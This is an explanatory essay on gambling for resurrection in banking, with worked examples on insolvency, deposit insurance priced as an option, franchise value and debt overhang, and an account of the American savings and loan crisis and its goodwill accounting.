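# Gambling for Resurrection in Finance, from Zombie Banks to Rogue Traders, and What Its Remedies Offer for AI

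## What gambling for resurrection means

Gambling for resurrection means taking a bet with a poor average return because only a win can rescue the bettor, while other people bear much of the loss if the bet fails. The standard example is a bank that owes more than it owns. Its owners have already lost their investment, so a cautious plan that recovers a little money doesn't help them, but a reckless one gives them a chance of getting their investment back. Economists were using the phrase by the end of the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which hundreds of mortgage lenders stayed open after becoming insolvent. Political scientists have since applied it to leaders who prolong losing wars, and it could also describe a failing company that stakes its survival on an AI system it cannot trust.

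*Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991) describes gambling for resurrection by thrifts, the savings and loan associations and savings banks that traditionally made American home loans. If an insolvent thrift made a risky investment that failed, its owners had little or nothing more to lose, and a public insurer, backed by the taxpayer, would cover the extra loss. If the investment paid off, the thrift might become solvent again, and the owners would keep the gain.

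### A bank that owes more than it owns

Suppose the owners of a new bank put in $5 million of their own money and collect $100 million in deposits. The bank lends out most of the $105 million and keeps the rest as cash. The loans and the cash are its assets. The deposits are debts, since depositors can ask for their money back. Equity is what the owners would keep if the bank sold all its assets at market value and paid all its debts. Here it is $5 million. Bankers and regulators also call it capital or net worth.

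Then some borrowers stop paying, and the loans lose 10 of their value.

| | Before the losses | After the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Assets (loans and cash) | 105 | 95 |
| Insured deposits | 100 | 100 |
| Equity | 5 | −5 |

The owners' stake absorbed the first 5 of the loss, but nobody has yet borne the other 5. The bank still owes its depositors 100, and its assets would sell for only 95, so somebody will eventually have to cover the difference. The bank is now insolvent, meaning its debts exceed the value of its assets.

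Equity is a source of funding whose special property is that it can absorb losses. Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, warn against picturing capital as something that banks hold or set aside. The healthy bank in the example lent out its 5 of equity along with the depositors' money. The insolvent bank, with equity of minus 5, may still have plenty of cash.

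### Why it can stay open

The bank with equity of minus 5 can still pay its bills, so it is not bankrupt in the everyday sense. Suppose 10 of its 95 in assets is cash. On an ordinary day, withdrawals and new deposits roughly cancel out. If the assets earn 5 per cent a year and the bank pays 4 per cent on deposits, it receives 4.75 and pays out 4 before wages and rent. After paying its staff, the bank may well be losing money, but slowly.

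It can even grow. If it offers savers a slightly better rate than its competitors and attracts another 20 in deposits, it has assets of 115 and deposits of 120. Its equity is still minus 5, but the managers have 20 in new cash to invest.

Illiquidity is a separate problem. Farag and colleagues describe it as a shortage of cash, or of assets that the bank can easily turn into cash, to repay depositors and other creditors. A solvent bank can be illiquid. If the healthy bank in the table had put nearly everything into thirty-year mortgages and its depositors wanted 20 back tomorrow, it would struggle to repay them despite its equity of 5. Central banks lend against good collateral partly to help solvent banks through such shortages.

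The same lending can keep an insolvent bank open. During the American thrift crisis, the economist Edward Kane wrote in *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform* (1987) that the managers of an illiquid institution can pay the depositors who ask for money as long as federal lenders make and renew loans to it. If the lenders refuse, they can push a solvent institution into legal failure. Whether a bank is paying its depositors is therefore poor evidence of whether it is solvent.

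A bank stays open until an official decides to close it. In a study of the thrifts, Brumbaugh (1987) wrote that an institution fails when the appropriate regulator closes it and sells or liquidates it. "Insolvent" therefore has several meanings, which Kane (1989) separated in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*. Economic insolvency means that debts exceed assets at market value. Accounting insolvency depends on the values in the books, which often record what the bank originally paid for an asset. Legal insolvency is a finding by the regulator, who has a good deal of discretion.

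These meanings of insolvency can diverge widely. A bank that bought two bonds at 50 each, one now worth 55 and the other 40, can sell the first, book a profit of 5 and keep the second in its accounts at 50. Its recorded equity rises, although the sale has made it no richer. A bank that fails the accounting test may also stay open. According to Brumbaugh (1989), 468 American thrifts with $126 billion in assets were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules at the end of 1986 but still operating, because their insurer did not have enough money to close them. The economic meaning matters most for the study of gambling because it reflects what the owners still have to lose.

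This works only while depositors stay. The Ohio thrift Home State Savings Bank had been economically insolvent for several years before customers lined up to withdraw their money in March 1985. A state-level guarantee fund covered its deposits, but the thrift's hidden losses were larger than the whole fund. Kane called this a rational run because anyone who reached the counter before the official declaration of insolvency got all their money back. Depositors who trust their guarantor have no such reason to rush to withdraw.

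### Limited liability, deposit insurance and moral hazard

Two legal arrangements decide who pays for the missing 5, and for anything the bank loses after that.

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they invested, so nobody can make the shareholders of the insolvent bank pay the 5. American deposit insurers did have the right to demand fresh capital from the owners of a troubled institution, but Kane observed that this right becomes less effective as the firm becomes insolvent. Owners will pay to avoid a takeover while they still have equity to save, but not once it has fallen below zero.

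Deposit insurance is a public guarantee that depositors get their money back, up to a limit, if their bank fails. It is mainly meant to protect savers and keep the financial system stable. *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023), by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), counts more than 140 national jurisdictions that have adopted it since the United States set up the FDIC in 1933. Unlike an ordinary insurance policy, which lists the hazards it covers and exceptions such as war, a deposit guarantee applies whatever the reason for the bank's failure, as Kane stressed. It pays out after a reckless bet just as it does after a recession, so savers can stop worrying about what their bank does with the money.

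Moral hazard is the incentive to take more risk when someone else protects you from the loss. Rolnick (1990) illustrated it with a casino in *The S&L crisis*, an editorial from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In his example, you have $200,000. You put half of it into a new insured bank, raise $1 million in deposits and bet the bank's entire $1.1 million on black at a roulette table that has only red and black numbers. You bet your other $100,000 on red. If red comes up, the bank is wiped out and the insurer repays the depositors, but your private bet doubles and you leave with the $200,000 you brought. If black comes up, the bank has $2.2 million and owes depositors $1 million, which leaves you with $1.2 million.

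Rolnick acknowledged that regulators do not let banks play roulette; his example shows only the direction of the incentive. A standard argument for making owners contribute more equity, which the FDIC endorses, is that higher capital makes shareholders more attentive to the downside of risk. The owner of Rolnick's imaginary bank still wanted to gamble, even though its equity was 9.1 per cent of its assets, which was high by the standards of 1990. But the owner had offset the risk to the $100,000 in the bank with an exactly opposite bet, which is rarely possible outside a casino.

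The roulette banker suffers from moral hazard but is not gambling for resurrection, because the wheel is fair and nobody is facing ruin. Risk shifting means raising the risk of a firm's assets so that the owners gain at the expense of creditors or an insurer, and healthy firms can do it too. Gambling for resurrection is the desperate form of risk shifting, in which the owners will accept even a bet with a poor average return because the safe course is certain to leave them with nothing.

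### Owners, supervisors and employees

Stories about failing banks tend to run together several people whose positions differ.

The owner of an insolvent bank wants it to take more risk and would keep the winnings. In a large bank, hired managers make the decisions, and they may be just as willing to take the risk. Kane thought that the managers of thrifts without capital came to see themselves as minor-league versions of Lee Iacocca, the executive who rescued the car maker Chrysler. Failing to revive the firm could do little more harm to their careers, and succeeding against the odds would make them heroes.

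A bank supervisor gambles through forbearance, the choice not to enforce capital rules on a failing institution, or not to close it. The supervisor is betting that, given time, interest rates will fall or property prices will recover, and the bank's shortfall will disappear without anyone having to announce it. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC* (Kane and Yu, 1994) reports that federal officials described forbearance as an efficient way to nurse weak banks and thrifts back to health, and such institutions do sometimes recover. But Kane argued that officials with short terms in office gain by postponing bad news until they have moved to a better job, and he described the outcome as joint gambling by regulators and the institutions they regulate. In Ohio, state examiners found the lending that eventually destroyed Home State in 1980, when the losses were still small.

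An employee who hides a loss can also gamble for resurrection. A rogue trader takes unauthorised positions, conceals them from the employer and, when they lose money, takes bigger ones to win it back. Nick Leeson did this at the London bank Barings until it collapsed in 1995. The employer may be solvent when this begins, but the trader faces ruin. The firm's shareholders, who would be the gamblers in an insolvent bank, are the victims in this case.

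### The conditions they share

The owner, the supervisor and the trader are all close to ruin. The owner faces closure of the bank, the supervisor a public failure on their watch, and the trader discovery. People with a good future have a reason to be careful. A healthy bank's owners expect years of profits, which economists call the bank's franchise value, and they would lose those profits if a bad bet closed the bank. The owners of an insolvent bank on the point of closure have little franchise value left to protect.

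The bettor's own loss is also capped. Limited liability caps it for shareholders. A trader who has hidden a loss of 50 million can expect dismissal and perhaps prison but could never repay the money, so letting the loss grow to 100 million leaves the trader personally little worse off. A supervisor's loss is less strictly capped. No law limits the damage to an official's reputation, but that damage probably does not double when a failed bank's deficit doubles, and a successor may hold the post by the time the bank fails.

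The gambler also needs access to someone else's money, because an insolvent gambler has none left to stake. Insured depositors supply it to the bank with little scrutiny. The trader uses the employer's funds, and the supervisor draws on an insurance fund and ultimately on taxpayers.

Finally, the bettor can act before anyone steps in. Kane wrote of insolvent firms trying to make a large profit before the insurer dealt with them, and repeated a comparison with the "Hail Mary", the long pass that a losing American football team throws in the last moments of a game. He thought the major risk for deposit insurers was that they would be too slow to use their power to close or take over a failing client. Traders gain time by falsifying records, and supervisors have time because few voters follow the true condition of local savings banks.

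People in this position have a motive to gamble, but they may not act on it. In a 2019 slide presentation on American banks around the thrift crisis and the global financial crisis, Palvia reports that distressed banks on average reduced their debts instead of gambling for survival.

### Where the terms came from

The vocabulary dates from the thrift crisis. In *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, Kane (1987) wrote about "zombie" savings and loans and accused Congress and the thrifts' insurer of splitting the industry into "the living and the living dead". A zombie bank now means an insolvent bank that stays open because people expect a government to cover its debts. The term spread quickly. Barry Popik's history of it, *Zombie Bank*, cites a newspaper columnist who wrote of zombie S&Ls in April 1987 and an Associated Press report from May that "the irreverent" spoke of zombie thrifts.

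Kane probably invented the term. Ohio State's obituary, *Edward J. Kane*, credits him with coining "zombie bank". In a 2009 newspaper column that Barry Popik quotes, the Oxford English Dictionary lexicographer Jesse Sheidlower said only that Kane "apparently" did so, because quotation marks around a word, such as those in Kane's title, often point to earlier use. The earliest example of the exact words "zombie bank" in Popik's collection comes from a congressional hearing in April 1988 and refers to a bank rather than a thrift.

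"Gambling for resurrection" has no such clear origin. Kane described the behaviour in 1987, but he wrote of "last-ditch" plays and "go-for-broke" investment. When Romer and Weingast presented their study at a conference in May 1990, they put the phrase in quotation marks and said others had already described the behaviour that way, so the phrase was evidently in use by then.

Four years later it entered political science. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) formally models a head of state who knows much more about a foreign conflict than the citizens do. The citizens cannot tell whether going to war was a sensible decision at the time, so they judge the leader by how the war turns out. Judging by outcome discourages reckless wars, but it sometimes removes a leader who made the best possible decision in a hard case. It also leads the leader to continue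 a war that is going badly, even though well-informed citizens would want to stop, because stopping would mean losing office.

The usual explanation for why insolvent banks gamble is that discipline is weak, because insured depositors do not monitor them and supervisors do not act. In Downs and Rocke's model, the leader instead gambles because of the discipline itself, since the penalty for admitting failure is as bad as the penalty for failing later. Game Theory 101's *Gambling for Resurrection*, a teaching page, now introduces the idea entirely through leaders who prolong wars they are losing. Economists also cite the war paper, and Palvia lists it among the models of distressed firms that take excessive risks.

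## Why a losing bet can pay the person who makes it

The insolvent bank has assets of 95 and insured deposits of 100. In this example, which ignores interest and running costs, a supervisor will inspect the bank in a year and close it if it is still insolvent. The managers can keep the 95 in safe assets or stake it on a property venture with a 20 per cent chance of gaining 25 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 35.

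| | Chance | Assets | Owners receive | Insurer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold safe assets | certain | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Bet wins | 20% | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| Bet loses | 80% | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Average of the bet | | 72 | 4 | 32 |

The bottom row weights each outcome by its probability. Average assets are 0.2 × 120 plus 0.8 × 60, or 72, so the bet loses an average of 23 of the bank's 95. Nobody who had to repay the depositors in full would make it. But the owners get nothing from the safe course and an average of 4 from the bet. The insurer's expected loss rises by 27, from 5 to 32. Of that 27, 4 goes to the owners and the other 23 is lost.

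A small bet would not help the owners. If the managers tossed a coin for 4, the bank would end the year with 99 or 91, insolvent either way. A bet is worth something to the owners only if it could win more than the missing 5. Beyond that, they care about the size and probability of the win, but not about the size of the loss. A venture with a 5 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 95 per cent chance of losing the same 35 would reduce average assets further, to 66.75. But it would raise the owners' expected payoff to 4.75, so they would choose it over the earlier venture even though it is the worse of the two.

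### When a solvent bank would take the same bet

The owners of a solvent bank can lose their equity, E, and the bank's franchise value, F, which is the worth of its future profits. Suppose the bank makes a bet that gains U with probability p and otherwise loses more than E. If the bet fails, the bank closes and the owners forfeit both E and F.

If they play safe, they keep E + F. If they bet, they have a chance p of ending up with E + F + U and otherwise get nothing. They prefer the bet when

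p(E + F + U) > E + F

which rearranges to

E + F < pU / (1 − p).

For the property venture, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 25 / 0.8, or 6.25. A bank with assets of 105, deposits of 100 and no franchise value is below that threshold. Its owners have 5 if they play safe and an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 if they bet, so they bet while the bank is still solvent. If the same bank expects future profits worth 2 today, its owners have 7 if they play safe and an average of 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 if they bet, so they refuse the bet.

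The condition does not include the size of the loss, 35. The threshold of 6.25 is the loss that would make the bet fair, because a 20 per cent chance of gaining 25 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 6.25 both come to 5. Owners with less than that at stake get better than fair odds, however much the insurer loses. This holds only while the loss would wipe them out. A bank with equity of 40 would survive the loss, so its owners would bear all of it and would turn down a venture that cost them 23 on average.

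For a bank that is insolvent and due to close, any chance of clearing the deficit, however small, is worth taking.

### Lenders who expect the gamble

The conflict also arises in firms other than banks. Jensen and Meckling (1976) tried to explain why the manager of a firm financed partly by debt and outside shareholders chooses activities that make the firm's total value lower than it would be under a sole owner. Risk shifting is the part of their theory that concerns debt.

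Berg and Heider (2024), in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, give the example of a firm that needs 80 for a project. The owner has 10 and borrows 70. A safe project returns 80, and a risky one returns 100 or 60 with equal probability. At 60 the firm goes bankrupt, which costs a further 10, so the risky project returns only 75 on average. If the lenders ask for only 70 back, the safe project leaves the owner with 10. The risky one pays the owner 30 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 15, so the owner chooses it.

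The lenders can work this out too. Because they cannot control which project the owner chooses, they demand a repayment of 90. They receive it half the time and get 60 less the bankruptcy cost the other half, for an average of 70 overall. The owner's expected payoff drops to 5, half of what it would be if the owner could credibly promise to play safe. In an ordinary firm, then, the owner pays in advance for the temptation to gamble.

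Insured depositors have no reason to demand the extra 20. The insurer could charge it instead, but in the early 1980s American deposit insurers charged a flat rate regardless of risk. In 1984 Pyle, a Berkeley finance professor writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, worried that deregulation was giving banks and thrifts more ways to exploit the flat rate. Brokers could now collect deposits from across the country in units small enough to be fully insured, so a bank that wanted to take more risk did not have to wait for local savers to fund it.

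### Deposit insurance as an option

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed how to calculate what the guarantee is worth to a bank by treating it as a put option, a right to sell something at a fixed price on a set date. *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, by Acker and Jacewitz, describes the guarantee as a promise by the guarantor to buy the bank's assets for the amount of its debts. The set date is the next audit. If the assets are worth more than the debts by then, the right to sell them is worthless. If the assets are worth 60 and the debts are 100, the bank in effect hands over the 60 and the insurer pays the 100.

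Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published a formula for pricing options in 1973, and Merton applied it to the guarantee. With the interest rate set to zero, as Acker and Jacewitz set it, the cost of the guarantee is

G = D × N(−d₂) − A × N(−d₁)

where d₁ = [ln(A/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here A is the value of the assets, D the deposits, T the number of years until the audit, and σ the volatility of the assets (the standard deviation of their yearly return). N(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. Roughly, the D term is what the insurer expects to pay out, and the A term is the value of the assets it expects to receive in exchange.

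Pyle put the volatility of long-term US Treasury bonds at 5 to 6 per cent a year and that of common stocks at 20 to 30 per cent. The table applies the formula to a bank whose assets are as volatile as those bonds and to one whose assets are as volatile as stocks, each with deposits of 100 and an audit in one year. The owners' stake is A − D + G, where A − D is the bank's equity and G is the value of a guarantee for which the owners pay nothing extra.

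| | Volatility 5% | Volatility 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Assets 105: cost of guarantee | 0.45 | 7.89 |
| Assets 105: owners' stake | 5.45 | 12.89 |
| Assets 95: cost of guarantee | 5.39 | 12.40 |
| Assets 95: owners' stake | 0.39 | 7.40 |

When the solvent bank moves from bond-like to stock-like assets, its owners gain about 7.4 and the insurer's liability grows by the same amount. For comparison, Acker and Jacewitz report that in 2023 the FDIC charged banks between 2.5 and 42 cents a year per $100 of their assessment base. The top rate is close to the 0.45 in the table and far below the 7.89. However, the average bank has equity of about 9.5 per cent of assets, so it is cheaper to insure than this one.

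Unlike the property venture, the option formula assumes that risky assets are fairly priced, so 105 of stocks is worth the same as 105 of bonds and the bank wastes nothing by switching. But the formula also shows how much waste the owners would tolerate. If the insolvent bank holds 95 in bond-like assets, the owners' stake is worth 0.39. If the managers exchanged these for stock-like assets worth only 70, the bank would lose more than a quarter of its assets, but the owners' stake would rise to 0.72.

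A longer time between audits raises the cost of the guarantee, as higher volatility does. If the solvent bank with bond-like assets goes four years without an audit instead of one, its guarantee costs about 2.1 instead of 0.45. The economist Paul Horvitz had argued that an insurer risks little, even on a risky bank, if it can monitor the bank's condition while the bank still has positive net worth. Pyle's calculations led him to a similar view, that monitoring banks and preventing insolvency mattered more than charging the right premium for risk. The weak point in Horvitz's argument is the assumption that the insurer can monitor the bank in time. Supervisors who relied on book values did not see that net worth had reached zero, or did not act when they saw it.

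### Future profits as a brake

Deposit insurance caused little trouble for most of the roughly fifty years before the thrift crisis of the 1980s, even though a flat-rate guarantee can make gambling profitable. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that franchise value, the worth of a bank's charter, had restrained banks until competition eroded the profits behind it. Banks then took on riskier assets and held less capital. Keeley's earlier working paper tested this explanation on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986.

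F had been keeping E + F above the threshold, so when F shrank, a bank could fall below the threshold without losing any equity.

Franchise value can come from sources other than good banking. Thomson (1987) divided the value of a thrift's charter into parts that included monopoly profits from laws restricting branching, cheap loans from a federal agency and, following Kane, the underpriced deposit guarantee. The guarantee can discourage risk by giving owners a reason to keep the bank open, but it is worth most to owners who take risks.

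A decade after Keeley's article, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz modeled the trade-off in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. In each period, banks choose between a prudent asset and a gambling asset. The prudent asset has the higher average return. The gambling asset pays more if it succeeds, but if it fails, the regulator closes the bank at once. The model therefore covers solvent banks deciding whether to start gambling, not zombie banks.

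Such a bank stays prudent as long as the extra profit from one round of gambling is smaller than the chance of failure multiplied by the franchise value it would lose. For the bank with equity of 5, one round of the property venture raises the owners' expected payoff from 5 to 6, a gain of 1. The chance of failure is 80 per cent, so a franchise worth more than 1.25 is enough to deter them. Adding 1.25 to the equity of 5 gives the earlier figure of 6.25. As competition grows, banks bid up the rates they offer savers until prudent lending earns hardly any profit. Franchise value then approaches zero and no longer deters gambling.

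Requiring owners to put up enough equity always stops the gambling in Hellmann and colleagues' model, because the owners then bear the loss themselves. Hellmann and colleagues call this the capital-at-risk effect. But they also assume that equity is an expensive way to fund a bank, so a higher requirement reduces future profits and therefore the bank's franchise value.

Suppose each extra 1 of equity costs the bank 0.04 a year more than it earns. If the owners discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, this lowers franchise value by 0.4, so E + F still rises by 0.6. If they discount at 3 per cent, it lowers franchise value by 1.33, so E + F falls by 0.33 and the requirement moves the bank closer to gambling. The perverse result therefore needs owners who are patient about future profits but demand a high return on new equity. This combination is unusual, and Hellmann and colleagues rule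 it out by assumption for the rest of their analysis.

Their other objection to relying on capital rules doesn't depend on the bank's owners being patient. Suppose a bank would do equally well by investing its existing deposits prudently or by gambling with them. Because gambling puts the bank's future at risk, it must bring a higher profit now. The bank can therefore gain by offering savers slightly more than its rivals do, drawing in their deposits and gambling with the larger sum. A capital rule alone can stop the gambling, but only if the regulator sets the requirement higher than it would otherwise need to be. Hellmann and colleagues show that, in their model, combining a lower requirement with a cap on deposit rates would leave savers equally well off and banks better off.

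Berg and Heider find another reason for restraint, which applies even without any franchise value. In their model, the firm can borrow again for a second period. Suppose it starts with assets of 100 and a debt of 70. If the owner takes the risky project and it fails, the firm has assets of 80 and a debt of 70, as in the earlier example, where suspicious lenders leave the owner with 5. If the project succeeds, the owner has 50. The average is 27.5, which is less than the 30 the owner keeps by playing safe.

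Firms with moderate debts avoid risk to protect their access to cheap loans, but firms with heavy debts have already lost that access, so they still gamble. An insured bank has less reason to avoid risk, because its depositors will keep lending to it cheaply whatever it does.

### Why the owners will not add capital

The owners of an insolvent bank could rescue it by putting in more money. Suppose they contribute 10, which raises assets from 95 to 105, against debts of 100. They have paid 10 for equity worth 5, and the other 5 covers the loss the insurer would have borne.

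Economists call this problem debt overhang. Shareholders bear the whole cost of an investment but share the benefit with the creditors (Hu, Yang and Zhu, 2025), so debt overhang can block even an excellent project. Suppose the bank could recover 9 from defaulting borrowers by spending 6 on lawyers and debt collectors. If the owners supplied the 6, assets would rise to 104 and their equity to 4, which is 2 less than they put in. They decline, although the project would have created 3 in value. Under the same conditions they accept the property venture, which destroys 23 in value.

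This can also happen at a solvent bank, such as the one with stock-like assets in the option table. If its owners add 5, the value of the guarantee falls from 7.89 to 6.19 because the insurer is less likely to have to pay. The owners' stake rises by only 3.3, and the insurer gains the other 1.7.

Anat Admati, Peter DeMarzo, Martin Hellwig and Paul Pfleiderer developed a general version of the argument in 2018. As Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz summarise it in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), once a firm has debts, its shareholders resist reducing them relative to its assets, because the reduction, other things being equal, benefits existing creditors. This resistance is strongest in distressed firms. If shareholders are forced to reduce the firm's debts, they would rather sell its assets than put in new equity.

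Debt overhang and risk shifting have the same cause. Changes in a failing bank's bad outcomes have little effect on its owners, so they won't pay to improve those outcomes and don't mind making them worse.

### A model in which limited liability lowers risk

Barik and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Can Limited Liability Increase Stability for Banks*, conclude the opposite, that limited liability makes banks more resilient. In their model, a bank divides its money between a safe account and a risky bond to maximise its expected payoff at the end of a year. For much of the year, a bank with limited liability holds less of the risky bond than a bank without it.

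The result comes from an approximation that Barik and Chakrabarty use to simplify the mathematics. With limited liability, the payoff in their model is the larger of the bank's final wealth X and a bankruptcy level F, which they set at 0.75 of its starting wealth. (This F is unrelated to franchise value.) The payoff is flat up to F and then rises in a straight line. Someone with that payoff likes risk, because gains count in full and losses stop at F. But the kink at F prevents a neat solution, so Barik and Chakrabarty replace the payoff with the closest curve of the form X raised to a power, which is 0.1821 in their numerical example. That curve rises steeply at low levels of wealth and flattens out at high ones, which is how economists represent a person who dislikes risk.

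Suppose a bank with wealth of 0.75 is offered a bet that would leave it with either 0.5 or 1.0, with equal probability. Under the true payoff, refusing is worth 0.75 and taking the bet is worth 0.875, because the bank gets 0.75 even if it loses, so the bank accepts. Under the substitute curve, refusing scores 0.949 and taking the bet scores 0.941, so the bank refuses. The substitute also removes most of the reward for winning. When wealth rises from 1.0 to 1.2, the true payoff rises by 0.2 and the substitute by about 0.03.

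The comparison is also lopsided, because the model's bank already takes as much risk as the rules allow when it has no limited liability. It cares only about its average wealth, and the risky bond has the higher average return, so it buys up to the cap, 83 per cent in the example. Limited liability could not have raised its risk further. Had Barik and Chakrabarty kept the true payoff, which rewards both a higher return and wider swings, the bank with limited liability would have had no evident reason to buy less than the cap.

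Barik and Chakrabarty's earlier paper, *Does Limited Liability Reduce Leveraged Risk?* (2022), looks partly at a bank that wants the least risk consistent with a target return, and it doesn't use the substitute curve. Limited liability caps the owners' losses, which raises their average return on any given set of loans, so the bank can reach its target with safer ones. This reasoning is sound for a bank with that aim, but the owners of a bank close to failure want the largest expected payoff and don't mind the risk.

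The 2022 proof shows that a bank maximising its return chooses loans with an average return no higher under limited liability than without it. Barik and Chakrabarty infer that the loans chosen under limited liability must be less risky. This follows only if risk and average return always rise together, which they do not in a gamble for resurrection. In the property venture, average assets fall from 95 to 72 while the risk goes up, so the paper's reasoning would wrongly class the venture as the safer choice.

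Limited liability can lead a firm to take more risk even when its owners dislike risk. In *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, Gollier, Koehl and Rochet model a risk-averse firm deciding how much to invest in a risky project. They prove that the firm always takes more risk with limited liability than with full liability. When its wealth is below some positive level, it "bets for resurrection" by investing as much as possible in the project.

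### Managers with something to lose

All these calculations concern owners, who rarely run a large bank. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed American banks cut their risk on average. As an alternative to the gambling theory, they list several forces that could push a distressed bank towards caution: the managers' reputations and dislike of risk, the threat of a run, conditions in the bank's bonds, franchise value and intervention by regulators.

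How well the threat of a run deters gambling depends on who funds the bank. Depositors above the insurance limit, and other banks that lend to it overnight, can pull their money as soon as they suspect a gamble, perhaps before it has had time to pay off. Hellmann and colleagues note that in models of this kind the threat of withdrawal reduces moral hazard but doesn't remove it. The threat does little to restrain a thrift whose depositors are all insured. Bond conditions also do little when a bank is funded almost entirely by insured deposits, because it has few bondholders to impose them.

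A manager's job can matter more to them than their shares. Suppose the manager of the insolvent bank owns 2 per cent of it and expects future pay worth 1 from staying in the post. The property venture adds 0.08 to the expected value of the manager's stake. But if the supervisor would leave the bank open without the venture and close it after a large loss, the venture also brings an 80 per cent chance of losing the job. That is an expected loss of 0.8 in future pay, so the manager refuses the bet even though the owners want it.

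Now suppose the supervisor will close the bank next year unless it recovers. Playing safe no longer saves the manager's job, but the bet offers a 20 per cent chance of keeping it. The manager's expected gain from the bet is 0.2 from the job and 0.08 from the shares, so the manager now favours it, as the owners do. Reputation can work the same way, restraining a banker whose record is still good but not the thrift managers Kane described.

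## The savings and loan crisis

In the first stage of the American savings and loan crisis, from 1980 to 1982, high interest rates made hundreds of thrifts insolvent. Officials kept most of them open and loosened the rules. In the second stage, over the next few years, old and new owners borrowed heavily from insured depositors and lent much of the money to property developers. When property prices fell, many of those loans failed. Cleaning up the industry eventually cost about $160 billion. Economists often treat the second stage as the standard case of gambling for resurrection, although some thrift owners were taking the money for themselves and others were unlucky.

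### Rising rates and old mortgages

Federal rules from the 1930s encouraged thrifts to make long-term home loans at fixed interest rates and to fund them with deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice. Thrifts made money as long as they paid less for deposits than they earned on mortgages. According to Brewer and Mondschean's *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s*, inflation ended this arrangement. The law capped the rates thrifts could pay, so when market rates rose above the cap in the 1970s, savers moved their money into Treasury bills and money market funds.

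In November 1978, regulators tried to slow the withdrawals by letting thrifts offer a six-month certificate whose interest rate followed the Treasury bill rate. More of the money stayed, but thrifts now paid market rates for it, while over 80 per cent of their assets were fixed-rate mortgages made when rates were lower. A thrift that had lent $100,000 at 8 per cent and now paid 12 per cent on the deposits behind the loan would lose $4,000 a year before paying its staff. Few thrifts outside California could offer adjustable-rate mortgages until 1979, and these could not help with the loans already on their books.

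The industry went from a profit of $781 million in 1980 to losses of $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. At market values, about two-thirds of all thrifts were insolvent. Tangible net worth is a less strict measure because it leaves old mortgages at their book value, though it excludes goodwill and other intangible assets. Even by that measure, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent at the end of 1982.

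The thrifts had taken a large risk on interest rates while they were solvent, and government policy had pushed them into it, so none of this was gambling for resurrection.

A national commission later estimated that closing the 415 thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), had reserves of $6.3 billion. Many officials thought the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell, so they left most of the thrifts open.

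They were partly right, because a sharp fall in rates in 1983 returned many traditional thrifts to profit. But thrifts that were insolvent on the tangible measure still held 35 per cent of the industry's assets that year, and they were free to grow.

### How regulators created capital

The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, cut thrifts' minimum net worth from 5 per cent of insured deposits to 4 per cent in November 1980 and to 3 per cent in January 1982. New thrifts had twenty years to reach the minimum, so in their first year they needed only a twentieth of it. The FDIC notes that an owner with $2 million could therefore run a thrift with $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year. The owner would have only 15 cents at stake for every $100 of assets, and with so little to lose would find many bad bets attractive.

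The Bank Board also changed the accounting rules, most importantly those for supervisory goodwill, an asset that a healthy thrift recorded when it took over an insolvent one. Suppose the insolvent thrift's only asset is a $100,000 mortgage paying 8 per cent, and it owes its depositors $100,000. Because new loans pay much more, the mortgage would sell for only $80,000. A buyer that pays nothing for the thrift takes on $80,000 of assets and $100,000 of debts, and is $20,000 worse off. The rules let the buyer record this $20,000 shortfall as goodwill.

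Goodwill makes sense in an ordinary takeover, because a buyer who pays more than a company's recorded value presumably sees something valuable that the accounts omit, such as loyal customers. In the takeovers of insolvent thrifts, goodwill measured only the amount by which a thrift's liabilities exceeded its assets.

The buyer then had to write off the goodwill gradually as an expense. The borrower still owed the full $100,000 on a mortgage that the buyer had recorded at $80,000, so the buyer could count the $20,000 difference as income over the life of the loan, usually about ten years. Before July 1982 the expense and the income cancelled out. The Bank Board then let thrifts spread the expense over as many as 40 years.

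| Each year, for the first ten years | Goodwill written off over 10 years | Goodwill written off over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the mortgage discount | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Goodwill expense | $2,000 | $500 |
| Net effect on reported profit | 0 | $1,500 |

After ten years the extra income would stop, with $15,000 of goodwill still to write off, but by then the owners might have sold the thrift.

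In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) work through an example of a larger takeover, including the cost of carrying the debt. The buyer takes on $3.8 billion in deposits, along with mortgages on which borrowers still owe $4 billion but which would sell for only $3 billion. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the $800 million gap between the deposits and the mortgages' market value costs the buyer $80 million a year. The accounting entries add $123 million a year to its profits for seven years. Although the deal is losing money, the buyer reports an annual gain of $43 million, which it can pay out as dividends.

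Thrifts' goodwill rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up two-thirds of the capital they reported under the Bank Board's rules. It stayed on their books for years. At the end of 1988, 390 thrifts reported capital of between 0 and 3 per cent of their assets under ordinary accounting rules. Brumbaugh calculated that without goodwill, their capital averaged 0.2 per cent.

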